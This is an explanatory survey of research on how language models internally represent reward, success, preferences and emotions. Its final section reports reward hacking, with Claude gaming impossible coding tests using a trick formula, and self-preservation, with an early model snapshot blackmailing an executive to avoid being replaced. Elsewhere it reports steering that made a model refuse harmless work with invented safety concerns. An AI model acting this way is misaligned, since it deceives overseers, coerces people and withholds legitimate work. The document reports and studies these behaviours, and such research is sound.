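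Other kinds of training also changed readings on the axis. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on worked solutions from one benchmark, readings rose on reference answers to new questions from that benchmark but not on those from another. They attribute this to growing confidence in the domain, though familiarity with the style of the answers could produce the same result. They also took readings on about 57,000 real user prompts, just before the model replied. The prompts with the lowest readings included "is Taiwan China?" and a request for a synopsis of *Swan Lake*. Those with the highest asked the model to extract specific facts from a supplied text.

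The team also built an axis for a different model, which other researchers had trained to recognise a fictional company's name as a sign of evaluation. That model's reading on the axis was higher before prompts that mentioned the company than before prompts that implied ordinary use, a difference the original model did not show. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model may associate evaluation with reward, or that evaluations may have clearer standards for success. If the first explanation is right, the axis might help to detect reward-seeking.

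### Reward in a meaningless maze

The favourite words got their high readings from training, but words already have meanings before preference training begins. *How's it going*, by Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov, tests what reward alone does to a model by using a maze with as little meaning as possible. The tiles are emoji with no obvious emotion. In one version, a ruler brings a reward, a card index brings a punishment, and a receipt is ordinary path. The model picks one of four directions at each step, and reinforcement learning teaches it to find rulers and avoid card indexes.

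The researchers then recorded the trained model's activations for moves that led to each kind of tile and computed two vectors:

v(reward) = mean h for ruler moves − mean h for the other two kinds of move

v(punishment) = mean h for card-index moves − mean h for the other two kinds of move

The two vectors were nearly opposite. The comparison includes the ordinary path because, with only rulers and card indexes, the second vector would be the first with its sign reversed, and their cosine would be −1 whatever the model had learned.

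Including the path reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the three kinds of move produced activations that were all equally far from one another, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. The formulas above would still give a cosine of −0.5, even though reward and punishment would not be opposites. A stricter test uses the path moves alone as the baseline for both vectors, and the same triangle would then give a cosine of +0.5. The researchers also ran this test, and the vectors still pointed in opposite directions.

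The emoji might have caused the effects if models associate rulers with being correct. To rule this out, Han and colleagues swapped the tiles so that the formerly punished emoji earned the reward, and the effects followed the reward rather than the emoji. They also report that the effects hold across model families and sizes, reinforcement learning algorithms, and models with and without instruction tuning.

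On tasks other than the maze, adding the punishment vector made the model describe itself more negatively, express uncertainty, refuse requests and backtrack to a pathological degree. The vector also made words about failure and impossibility more likely, and it aligned with the model's representations of negative emotions. The reward vector did the opposite. Han and colleagues conclude that the two vectors mark the ends of a *functional welfare axis*, which tracks how well things are going relative to the model's goals.

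Africa, in *functional-wellbeing*, reports a replication with rewards of +20 for the good tile, −10 for the bad one and −0.1 for each ordinary step. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the cosine between the two vectors went from +0.15 early in training to −0.86 later, close to the original study's −0.85. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reached −0.54. If the replication compared each kind of move with the other two, as the original did, that figure is hardly stronger than the triangle would give. In a Llama model that never mastered the maze, the cosine was +0.09. Africa took these measurements in the network's late layers because in the early layers the tiles being different emoji is enough to make the cosine strongly negative in every model.

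### Recruited or created

Han and colleagues say that reinforcement learning recruited the axis rather than created it. On their account, the untrained model already has a direction that affects its confidence, the mood of its writing and its willingness to continue, but nothing in the maze is connected with that direction at first. Training then associates rulers with one end and card indexes with the other, and the vectors from the trained model show where the direction is.

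The main evidence comes from adding vectors from a maze-trained model to the activations of a copy that had never seen the maze. The copy showed the same changes in sentiment, confidence, backtracking and refusal. The effects also appeared in models that had only been pretrained. In models without maze training, the axis did not distinguish good tiles from bad ones, as one would expect if that training links the axis to the tiles.

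In 2025, Ward, Lin and colleagues used a base model's activations to compute a direction for backtracking. Adding it made the associated reasoning model backtrack but did not have that effect on the base model. The direction therefore existed before the later training but influenced backtracking only afterward. If the maze vectors had likewise worked only in maze-trained models, the word "recruited" would have been at least partly wrong.

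Other findings would count against it. One would be a model that mastered a neutral maze without its reward and punishment vectors lining up with any older direction, which would show that such learning does not generally work by recruitment. The Llama run doesn't show this, because that model did not learn the task. Another would be that vectors from a contrast unrelated to reward had the same effects. As a control, Han and colleagues computed the maze vectors before training, and these showed little relation to good and bad emotions.

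A more serious complication is that the effects largely persisted in a control that replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. So the recruitment doesn't need a reward signal. The model may only need to learn which kind of move to make and which to avoid. The axis could then represent something like "this is what I am supposed to be doing", which overlaps with doing well but is not the same. Outside the maze, Han saw no clear sign that the trained models liked the rewarded emoji, though the team did not test this rigorously.

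Most of the evidence about behaviour also comes from steering, which can push activations further than they go in ordinary use. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the axis in Google's Gemma 3 27B and measured the model's position on it without steering, while a simulated user kept rejecting the model's answers. The model moved towards the punishment end, and it moved most when the rejected answers were to ordinary requests. A second model rated how frustrated the replies sounded, and its ratings also rose most in that setting. But Gemma's own reports of negative feeling rose most when the user kept changing the requirements. Jhaveri and colleagues suspect that there is a family of related states rather than one. Africa co-wrote this paper, so it isn't a wholly independent check on the replication.

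### Success, confidence or something broader

Expected success and confidence usually rise and fall together, so most of these experiments can't separate them. They differ when a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence or a right answer with low confidence.

The value neurons are the strongest candidates for an estimate of success, because the probe was trained on actual results. But much of what they predict can be predicted from the question, and deleting them shows that the model needs them, not what it uses them for. The value axis looks more like confidence. It affects how much a model explains, whether it expresses self-doubt and how it rates its own chances, and it can rise because a variable has a favourite name. Jiang and colleagues describe it as an estimate of success that adjusts the model's confidence, but their evidence that it adjusts confidence is stronger than their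 evidence that it estimates success.

Confidence alone does not explain the functional welfare axis. On mathematics and general knowledge questions, the axis was higher for right answers than for wrong ones even when the model was equally confident in both. Its effects on mood and refusal suggest that it represents something broader than confidence. Those effects would also fit a direction for pleasant and unpleasant text in general. People who write gloomily often write about failure, doubt and giving up, so a model pushed towards that kind of writing might fail, express doubt and give up without estimating anything.

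Jhaveri and colleagues raise a different objection, that knowing a model's estimate of its own success does little to help predict what it will do next. A model that is failing might cheat or give up. The estimate can still be real without determining the response, just as a chess player who knows the game is lost can resign or set a trap.

The value axis and the functional welfare axis may be largely the same direction. Both came from Qwen models, among others, and steering along either one changes backtracking and confidence. Jiang and colleagues note the agreement. A researcher could test this by building both axes in one model, measuring the cosine between them, and checking whether either still works after its overlap with the other is removed. The value neurons are less likely to be part of the same signal. Xu and colleagues deleted them in layers 2 to 5, whereas the value axis in Qwen3-8B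 takes on its later direction only after layer 13, and that direction is nearly perpendicular to the earlier one.

The revaluation test from the previous section would help show what each signal measures. Suppose a teacher asks a model for a program with a hidden bug, as an exercise for students. Once the bug is in place, the model has succeeded, so an estimate of success should rise, while a detector of correct code should fall. Asking for a convincing account of despair would similarly separate success from mood, because a model that writes it well is succeeding at something gloomy.

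## Preferences inside language models: one scale or many

An estimate of how well a task is going is not enough to determine which task a model would prefer. A language model repeatedly offered a choice between writing a limerick and fixing a spreadsheet tends to choose the same task, and at least two kinds of mechanism could produce that consistency.

A model might score every option on a single scale, perhaps 2 for limericks and 0 for spreadsheets, and usually pick the option with the higher score. Economists call such a score a *utility*. *Shard theory*, which Turner helped to develop, instead describes an agent as a bundle of separate pulls, or shards. Each shard grew out of reinforcement in particular situations and influences choices mainly in situations like those. A model with a limerick shard might eagerly choose limericks in a playful chat and ignore them in an office, without having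 an overall score for limericks.

If a model has one scale, a researcher can measure it once and use it to predict choices in new situations, but with shards the researcher also has to work out which ones a new situation will activate.

### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

A small network that moves a mouse through mazes illustrates the idea of shards. Langosco and colleagues trained it on mazes where the cheese, which gave the reward, always lay near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. In 2023 a team that included Turner examined this network in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*.

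The team tried to predict the mouse's choice from four distances in mazes with a fork, where one path led to the cheese and the other towards the corner. The strongest factor was how close the cheese was to the corner, where it had always been during training. The mouse was also less likely to go for the cheese when it was a long walk from the fork. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the team accounted for the length of the walk. It would not affect an agent that chose only by discounted reward, because only the walk determines how long the reward takes to arrive. The distance from the fork to the corner had the opposite effect to the one the team expected, and they could not explain why. Together, the four distances predicted the choice correctly in 83.3% of new mazes, compared with 69.1% for always guessing "cheese".

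The team then tried to remove the pull of the cheese and leave the pull of the corner. They recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector from the activations as the mouse moved, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the corner. They could also draw the mouse to many places in a maze by raising a single activation, out of tens of thousands, at the matching position in the network's internal map.

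The cheese vector behaves more like a description than a desire for cheese. Adding it did very little, and a vector from one maze usually failed in another unless the cheese was in about the same place. That would make sense if the vector represented the presence of cheese at a particular location, although subtracting it did not always have the same effect as removing the cheese.

The team also warns that the network's goals are richer than a cheese shard plus a corner shard. A believer in a single scale could accept all of this by saying that the cheese's score depends on the four distances. But if scores can depend on anything, the single-scale theory can fit any behaviour. It makes a prediction only if an option's score is required to stay roughly the same whatever the alternative is, and across a reasonable range of contexts.

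### Fitting a scale to choices

To fit a scale, researchers have a model choose one option from each of many pairs, then search for the scores, or utilities, that make those choices most probable. The simplest method uses the same formula as reward models, in which the function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Suppose a poem, a translation and a spreadsheet have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The formula predicts that the model will choose the poem over the translation 73% of the time, the translation over the spreadsheet equally often, and the poem over the spreadsheet 88% of the time.

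Now suppose the first two rates hold, but the model chooses the poem over the spreadsheet only 60% of the time. A difference of 0.4 between the scores of the poem and the spreadsheet would give that 60%. If the translation's score is halfway between theirs, it is 0.2 from each, and the formula predicts 55% for both of the other comparisons, where the model's rate is 73%. Moving the translation's score up or down improves one prediction and worsens the other, so no set of scores fits all three rates.

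Swapping the logistic curve for another would not help. If the translation is above the spreadsheet, the poem must be further above the spreadsheet than above the translation, so the poem should beat the spreadsheet at least 73% of the time. Statisticians call this requirement *strong stochastic transitivity*.

### Larger models, more coherent choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted scales of this kind to 23 language models. They used 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent.

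Their formula gives each outcome a spread, s, as well as an average score, μ, since a model's answers about some outcomes are more erratic than its answers about others:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[s(x)² + s(y)²] )

The function Φ, which comes from the bell curve, turns any number into a probability, much as σ does.

Larger models were more coherent by several measures. They had firmer preferences, and a single set of scores predicted more of their choices. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, made up less than 1% of the sampled triples in the largest models. In larger models, the score for a gamble was also closer to the average score of its possible outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

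Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives at stake and calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly. Such exchange rates can magnify small differences in utility. The calculation assumes that the utility of N lives is a ln N + b, with a and b fitted separately for each country. If a is 0.2 for both countries, a difference of only 0.46 in b produces a tenfold exchange rate.

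### Scales that shift

A model that answers one type of question coherently may still give different answers elsewhere. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no writing task. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But on average 60.8% of a model's outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in that region. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

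The wording of the prompt mattered much less than the context. In a related experiment about countries, changing the context significantly shifted the choices of one Llama model in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the reader wants, and a school essay could plausibly produce either. The same framing can also have opposite effects in different model families, as *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found for choices between short-term and long-term rewards.

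Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) challenge the single scale more directly in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They had seven models compare 50 items of the same kind, such as jokes, cities by population, or people whom a runaway car might hit. In nearly every case, the violations of strong stochastic transitivity were larger than random variation around one scale would produce, even with the wording and order of the options held fixed. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

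Their explanation is that a model contains several rankings and draws on one of them each time it answers. This could easily produce the puzzling rates for the poem, the translation and the spreadsheet:

| Ranking, from best to worst | How often the model uses it |
|---|---|
| Poem, translation, spreadsheet | 60% |
| Spreadsheet, poem, translation | 13% |
| Translation, spreadsheet, poem | 13% |
| Spreadsheet, translation, poem | 14% |

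The poem beats the translation in 73% of answers (60% + 13%), and the translation beats the spreadsheet in 73% (60% + a different 13%). But the poem beats the spreadsheet in only 60%, when the model uses the top ranking. Each ranking is consistent, but mixing them produces inconsistent preferences, as can happen when a group of people votes.

Some of the violations may simply reflect unequal noise, because the test assumes that every option is equally noisy. Suppose A scores 1 while B and C both score 0, and the spreads are 0.5 for A and B but 3 for C. Under Mazeika and colleagues' formula, A beats B 92% of the time, B and C tie, and A beats C only 63% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though all three options are scored on one scale. Unequal noise cannot explain a cycle like the one with the athlete, though, because the option with the higher average score always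 wins more than half the time.

Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures of rankings often predicted new pairs better than a single ranking did, although one ranking was enough for some models. Having several rankings doesn't necessarily mean that a model has several sets of values. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared cities by population, two of its rankings put Denver third and its main ranking put it 41st. Denver is actually 19th, and the disagreement between the rankings looks like plain confusion about the city.

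The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues mostly compared very different outcomes, and a rough scale is enough to rank those without cycles. Chawla and colleagues compared similar items, used smaller models and applied a stricter test. A model could fairly consistently rank saving a life above receiving a parrot, but be inconsistent about which of two jokes is funnier.

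Even a scale that fits well may have little influence beyond the choices used to fit it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports the writing-competition experiment mentioned earlier. Its fitted scales predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, but judges preferred the work models wrote for a high-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

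### A preference vector in the activations

All of this evidence comes from outside the model. Gilg and colleagues looked for a scale inside Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, and found the preference vector mentioned earlier.

The researchers collected 6,000 tasks, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They showed the model two tasks at a time, had it complete whichever one it chose, and fitted a utility for each task from these choices. They then gave the model each task alone, recorded its activations at the end of the request, and trained a probe on 4,000 of the tasks to predict the utilities from these activations. The probe's weights are the preference vector. Since the model sees only one task when the researchers record its activations, the probe can't be detecting a choice the model has already made between two.

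| Correlation between predicted and measured utility | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Tasks on a topic left out of the probe's training | 0.834 | 0.872 |

The text-encoder control did worse for both models, and the gap was wider on the left-out topics. The preference vector also separated true statements from false ones, so it may represent something broader than a liking for certain tasks.

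The readings changed when the model's preferences changed. Adding "you adore cheese" to the prompt raised both the readings for tasks about cheese and the model's tendency to choose them, and across many such prompts the two changes correlated at about 0.95. In a subtler test, the researchers gave the model a ten-sentence biography and altered one sentence to make the character either love or hate some subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the task on that subject showed the largest change in Gemma's readings out of 50 tasks.

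The most striking change came from asking the model to play an evil character who enjoys cruelty. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, added a compliant answer to each request, and took a reading at the end of each answer. The table gives Gemma's average reading for harmful requests minus its average for harmless ones.

| Probe | Default assistant | Evil persona |
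|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

With the evil persona, the harmful tasks scored higher on the preference vector, while they still scored lower with the text encoder. Gilg and colleagues infer that the model represents the tasks the evil persona likes as good along the same direction it uses for the assistant. But the reversal was clear only in Gemma, and only at the end of the answer. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's request in both models, the persona shrank the difference in scores without reversing it.

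Steering gave the strongest evidence that the vector affects choices. Gilg and colleagues added the vector to Gemma's activations over the words of one task and subtracted it over the words of the other. The model then chose the first task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when the signs were reversed. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. The researchers picked the final steering strength after seeing some of the results, which may exaggerate the effect but could hardly explain one this large.

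Steering Gemma's activations on the words of the tasks worked best in layers 17 to 26. In layers 28 to 34, the decision seems to be present at the token that ends the user's message. When the researchers replaced that token's activations with those from a prompt listing the same tasks in the opposite order, Gemma switched its choice more than half the time. One interpretation is that the model first rates each task and then stores a decision that later layers carry out.

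In a small pilot with Qwen, steering changed the choice rate by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, even though the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better. So the vector passes all three tests of an evaluative representation in Gemma, but fails the steering test in Qwen. When the researchers deleted the vector from Gemma's activations, 98% to 99% of its choices stayed the same, and deleting a random direction changed more choices than deleting the vector did. Gemma can evidently use the vector to choose, but doesn't need it.

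### The same direction in other characters

If the vector represented only what the default assistant likes, it would predict other personas' preferences poorly. Gilg and colleagues tested this with six characters created by prompting Gemma: the evil one, a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. They measured each character's preferences separately, then tried to predict them with the probe they had trained on the assistant.

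The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's, so using the assistant's preferences to predict the character's would point slightly in the wrong direction. The assistant's probe, applied to activations recorded while the model played the evil character, predicted that character's utilities with a correlation of +0.243. This prediction is in the right direction but weak, accounting for only about 6% of the variation between tasks. The researchers tested all 42 ways of training a probe on one persona and applying it to another, and each time the probe predicted the second persona's utilities better than the first persona's utilities did.

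Steering carried over more fully to the other characters, with the assistant's vector moving their choices from about 5% to about 95% on average. It could even make the evil character pick a harmless task over a harmful one, which is evidence against the idea that the vector just represents "do what the persona prompt asks".

The transfer between personas has limits. Each probe's predictions were biased towards the preferences of the persona it came from. Gilg and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, rather than prompting it to act like one, and the transfer almost vanished, with correlations of −0.10 in one direction and +0.05 in the other. Fine-tuning can't be the whole reason, because a probe did transfer to eleven fine-tuned characters in a much smaller Llama model. Gilg and colleagues suggest that larger models may have enough capacity to represent their personas' preferences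 separately.

These findings partly support both theories. Within one persona, a probe trained without any mathematics tasks can still predict how much the model likes them, as one would expect if the model used a common scale rather than unrelated preferences for each topic. But the scores depend on context, as shard theory would predict. The same harmful request can score near the bottom for one character and near the top for another. Many context-dependent influences might feed into a shared signal that lets the model compare its options, much as Byrnes's thought assessors feed into a single valence.

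The method is also somewhat biased towards finding one scale. Gilg and colleagues reduced the model's choices to one number per task before they looked inside, so the probe had only one scale to learn. If Gemma switches between several rankings, the probe would have learned something like their average. When the researchers removed the vector and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe predicted new tasks almost as well as the first but did badly on topics it had not seen. They interpret the directions that remained as quirks of particular topics.

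### Liking a task and expecting to succeed

The preference vector seems to represent how strongly the model prefers to do a task, while the value axis seems to represent how confident the model is in what it is already doing. Both seem to register that something is good, but they can differ, just as a person can expect to iron well and still hope that someone else will do the ironing.

An experiment by Jiang and colleagues supports this distinction. They gave Qwen3-8B lists of words to choose from and steered the model along the value axis at one of the listed words in the user's message. Without steering, the model picked that word about 38% of the time. Steering the word up the axis did not make the model choose it more often, and strong steering in either direction made the model choose it less often.

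They then tried a direction they call the boundary axis. They derived it from the same guessing games as the value axis, but by comparing the paragraph after the player's first success with the one before any success. When they added this direction to a word, the model chose that word 44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%. Jiang and colleagues think the boundary axis represents how good something is, meaning how likely it is to win the user's approval. They think the value axis has no effect in the user's message because the assistant hasn't yet done anything to be confident about.

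The failure to steer with the value axis would mean little on its own, because the preference vector also failed to steer a larger Qwen model. The boundary axis result makes the failure more informative, since it shows that steering an option in the user's message can affect what this model picks. But the boundary axis's gain of about 6 points is much smaller than the preference vector's effect in Gemma, and nobody has compared the preference vector and the value axis in the same model.

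The distinction affects how to interpret a reading taken during bad behaviour. If the reading on the value axis is high while a model writes a scam email, it may reflect only an estimate that the email is going well. The model might still have chosen a different task if offered one.

### Where the scale has its zero

Even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether any of the options are good. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 predict the same choices as 102, 101 and 100, or as −1, −2 and −3, because only the differences enter the formula. A model with the negative utilities would dislike every task and still pick the least bad one. The preference vector has the same limitation because it was trained on utilities of this kind.

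Trhlik and colleagues set the zero point by giving the outcome "no change" a utility of 0. This is a reasonable convention, but some of their results depend on it. They define the exchange rate between two outcomes as the ratio of their utilities, and report that for the median pair this rate was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another. Moving the zero changes these ratios. If utilities of 2 and 1 both go up by 1, their ratio falls from 2 to 1.5, though the model's predicted choices stay the same. The exchange rate between American and Japanese lives avoids this problem because it compares the numbers of lives that have equal utility.

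Finding a real zero requires a different kind of choice, in which the model can have something or go without it. A researcher could let the model end a conversation, or offer it a choice between outcome X alone and X with Y. If it prefers X with Y, Y is presumably above zero.

*AI Wellbeing* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such a point for AI assistants, a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. The paper studies functional wellbeing, meaning that a model behaves as though some things are good for it and others bad, and doesn't claim that current models are conscious. It finds that models try to end bad experiences when they can, and that several independent measures of wellbeing agree more closely in larger models. In a summary of the study, the Center for AI Safety lists creative work and kindness among the things that raise wellbeing, and insults, tedious tasks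 and attempts to get around a model's safeguards among those that lower it.

If different methods put the zero point in the same place, that is some evidence that it isn't just a convention. But larger models also represent more accurately which conversations people find unpleasant, and that information could affect every measure in the same way. Ending a conversation has its own consequences, so the choice to end one may not reflect the score. A model trained to leave abusive chats might do so whatever score it gave them.

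A refusal alone does not show which side of zero a task is on. In Gemma, strong steering against the preference vector made the model refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns about them. Strong steering in the other direction also made it refuse work, on the grounds that the work was beneath it. When asked to rate its willingness from 1 to 10, the model answered 0 at one extreme of steering and 12 at the other.

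## Appraisals and emotion concepts

A single score can show that a task is going badly, but not why or whether it can be fixed. Psychologists who study emotion think people make these judgements constantly, and call them appraisals. According to appraisal theory, an emotion comes from how someone judges a situation in relation to their goals. The same redundancy notice might frighten a person with debts and relieve one who was about to resign.

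Richard Lazarus, one of the theory's founders, divided appraisals into two groups. Primary appraisal concerns whether a situation matters to a person's goals and whether it helps or harms them. Secondary appraisal concerns who is responsible and whether the person can cope. The psychologist Klaus Scherer proposed that the mind runs through a series of checks, starting with whether an event is relevant, then its consequences, the person's power to deal with it, and how it fits their standards. *Start Your EM(otion En)gine* (2023), which compares theories of emotion for use in video-game characters, describes goal relevance as a gatekeeper to the rest of the process.

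These judgements separate emotions that are about equally unpleasant. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) gives the example of anger, which responds to a slight against oneself, and indignation, which responds to a broken norm. Fear responds to a present, identified threat, while anxiety responds to a vague future one.

### Two failing tests

Suppose a coding agent has one test that keeps failing, and only a 20% chance of getting it to pass before its budget runs out. In one case, the agent broke the code with an earlier edit and has to find the mistake. In another, the test needs a server that somebody else runs, the server is down, and it may or may not come back in time. If a passing test earns a reward of 1 and there is no discounting, the numbers are:

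| | Agent's own mistake | Somebody else's server |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the situation | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Action value of searching the code | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Action value of waiting | 0 | 0.2 |
| Cause | The agent | Somebody else |
| Control | Some | None |

A critic would give both situations the same value. In the first, a person might feel guilty but determined, and would probably keep debugging. In the second, they might feel helpless, and would probably tell the user about the server.

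Action values capture part of this difference. The agent's choice of action matters in the first case but not in the second, so the gap between the best and worst action values is a rough measure of control. Cause is harder to recover because it lies in the past, and values only predict future reward. It also can't be inferred from control. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), which uses 17 appraisal dimensions, points out that someone can be responsible for starting a situation and then lose control of it. For example, an agent that deletes the only copy of a file has caused the loss but can't reverse it.

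### Appraisals in reinforcement learning

Researchers built appraisals into reinforcement learning agents long before current language models. The survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) describes a 2008 system by Marinier and Laird that used many of Scherer's dimensions, including suddenness, control and power. A 2011 system by Sequeira and colleagues used only novelty, relevance, valence and control. The survey notes that appraisal dimensions like these overlap with intrinsic motivation, in which an agent generates some of its own reward, for example as a bonus for visiting new places.

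Sequeira and colleagues defined the relevance of a state s as

relevance(s) = 1 / (1 + d(s))

where d(s) is the estimated distance to the goal. Relevance is 1 at the goal, 0.5 one step away and 0.1 nine steps away.

This formula doesn't quite capture what Lazarus meant. Suppose the coding agent is one step from finishing when a test shows it must redo the whole design, which puts it nine steps away. The formula lowers the relevance from 0.5 to 0.1, although the failure matters a lot to the agent's goal. The formula measures something closer to how well things are going. Responsibility and personal standards have no obvious counterpart among rewards and values, unless they affect what happens next. A designer could add them as extra variables, but would then be specifying the appraisals rather than finding them in what the agent learned.

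Language models don't need a designer to do this, since their training text includes many descriptions of people appraising things. Early results were mixed. In *Investigating Large Language Models' Perception of Emotion Using Appraisal Theory*, Yongsatianchot, Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella (2023) gave three OpenAI models, including GPT-4, a clinical questionnaire of stressful stories that unfold in stages. The models' answers changed during a story much as people's do, but they did not vary as appraisal theory predicts with appraisals such as how controllable the situation was.

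*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) later used probes to look for appraisals, such as pleasantness and agency, inside a small Llama model. Appraisals help distinguish emotions. For example, guilt and pride both involve seeing oneself as the cause, but only pride is pleasant.

### Extracting 171 emotions

In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a much larger study that looked for whole emotions instead of separate appraisals. They started with 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in all. The stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, thoughts and circumstances without naming it.

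The model then read the stories while the researchers recorded its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Each emotion's vector is a difference between averages:

v(emotion) = mean h over stories with that emotion − mean h over all the emotions

The team also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral conversations.

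The resulting vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. Changing the dose from 1,000 mg to 8,000 mg raised the reading for "terrified" in the later layers, although the user sounded just as cheerful. The model had combined the dose with the rest of the message and represented the danger, which is much like an appraisal.

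The main axis on which the vectors differ, which accounts for 26% of the variation, runs from unpleasant emotions to pleasant ones. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier psychological study, position on this axis correlated with the pleasantness ratings at 0.81. A second axis, which accounts for 15% of the variation, correlated at 0.66 with *arousal*, which is high for rage and excitement and low for serenity.

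*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated this part of the study on the base model Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 new stories from Claude. The correlation was 0.72 for pleasantness and 0.67 for arousal. The arousal result depended on including all 171 emotions and on reading the later layers, so Hollowell does not count it as a replication.

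This arrangement is weak evidence about how a model evaluates anything. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 with pleasantness in Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed vectors that the network looks up before it processes a text. Much of the pattern therefore comes from how people use the words, as Sofroniew and colleagues had expected. Models with similar arrangements can also behave very differently. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared a Qwen model and a Llama model at opposite extremes on measures of compliance, and found that their patterns of similarity between emotions still had a correlation of 0.81.

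### Sixty-four activities

The evidence that the vectors are related to evaluation starts with Claude's preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a list of 64 activities and asked Claude which it would prefer from every possible pair, presenting each pair in both orders. They converted the answers into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

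They then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and took readings on the words that described the activity. The correlation with the Elo scores was 0.71 for "blissful" readings and −0.74 for "hostile" readings.

Next they steered the model on the words describing half the activities and left the others alone. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' Elo scores by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would then be chosen 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the better a vector's readings predicted preference, the more steering with it changed preference (a correlation of 0.85).

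These results resemble the effect of the preference vector in Gemma, though Claude only had to name its choice and Gemma had to carry out the task. The steering was also strong, at half the average size of the model's activations.

The link with pleasantness may not hold for other models. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, cites a result from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model. Across the models compared there, task preferences correlated at 0.35 to 0.43 with the arousal of the emotion readings, but at only −0.14 to 0.22 with their pleasantness. Anthropic concluded that the readings reflected engagement more than positive feeling.

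### Desperation, cheating and blackmail

Sofroniew and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven programming tasks that have no honest solution. One was to write a function that sums a list of numbers faster than Python can. The lists in the tests happened to be evenly spaced, so a model could pass with a formula that gives wrong answers for most other lists. In one transcript, the "desperate" reading rose as attempts failed and fell once this trick had passed the tests. Anthropic reports a similar pattern in Claude Mythos Preview.

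In a different test, the model acts as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive called Kyle is about to have it replaced and that he is having an affair. The researchers used an early snapshot of the model because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test. Without steering, the snapshot blackmailed Kyle 22% of the time.

Steering changed both behaviours dramatically. Its strength here is a fraction of the usual size of the activations.

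| Behaviour | Vector and strength | Steered away from the emotion | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on the tests | Desperate, 0.1 | about 5% | about 70% |
| Cheating on the tests | Calm, 0.1 | about 65% | about 10% |
| Blackmail | Desperate, 0.05 | 0% | 72% |
| Blackmail | Calm, 0.05 | 66% | 0% |

The model's text did not always show the cause of the cheating. When the team steered the model towards desperation on the list problem, it cheated in a composed, methodical tone, so a person who read only the reasoning would have had little warning. When the team steered it away from calm, its text included capitals and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat.

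Pleasantness alone can't explain the blackmail results, because adding "happy" and adding "sad" both made blackmail less common. Appraisal theory suggests a reason. Sadness typically follows a loss that nobody can undo, while desperation involves a threat that drastic action might still avert, a difference that a single pleasantness score wouldn't capture. But the researchers steered with whole emotions, and "desperate" differs from "sad" in urgency and intensity as well as control. A better test would vary only control, using stories whose characters are equally unhappy but differ in whether they can change their situation.

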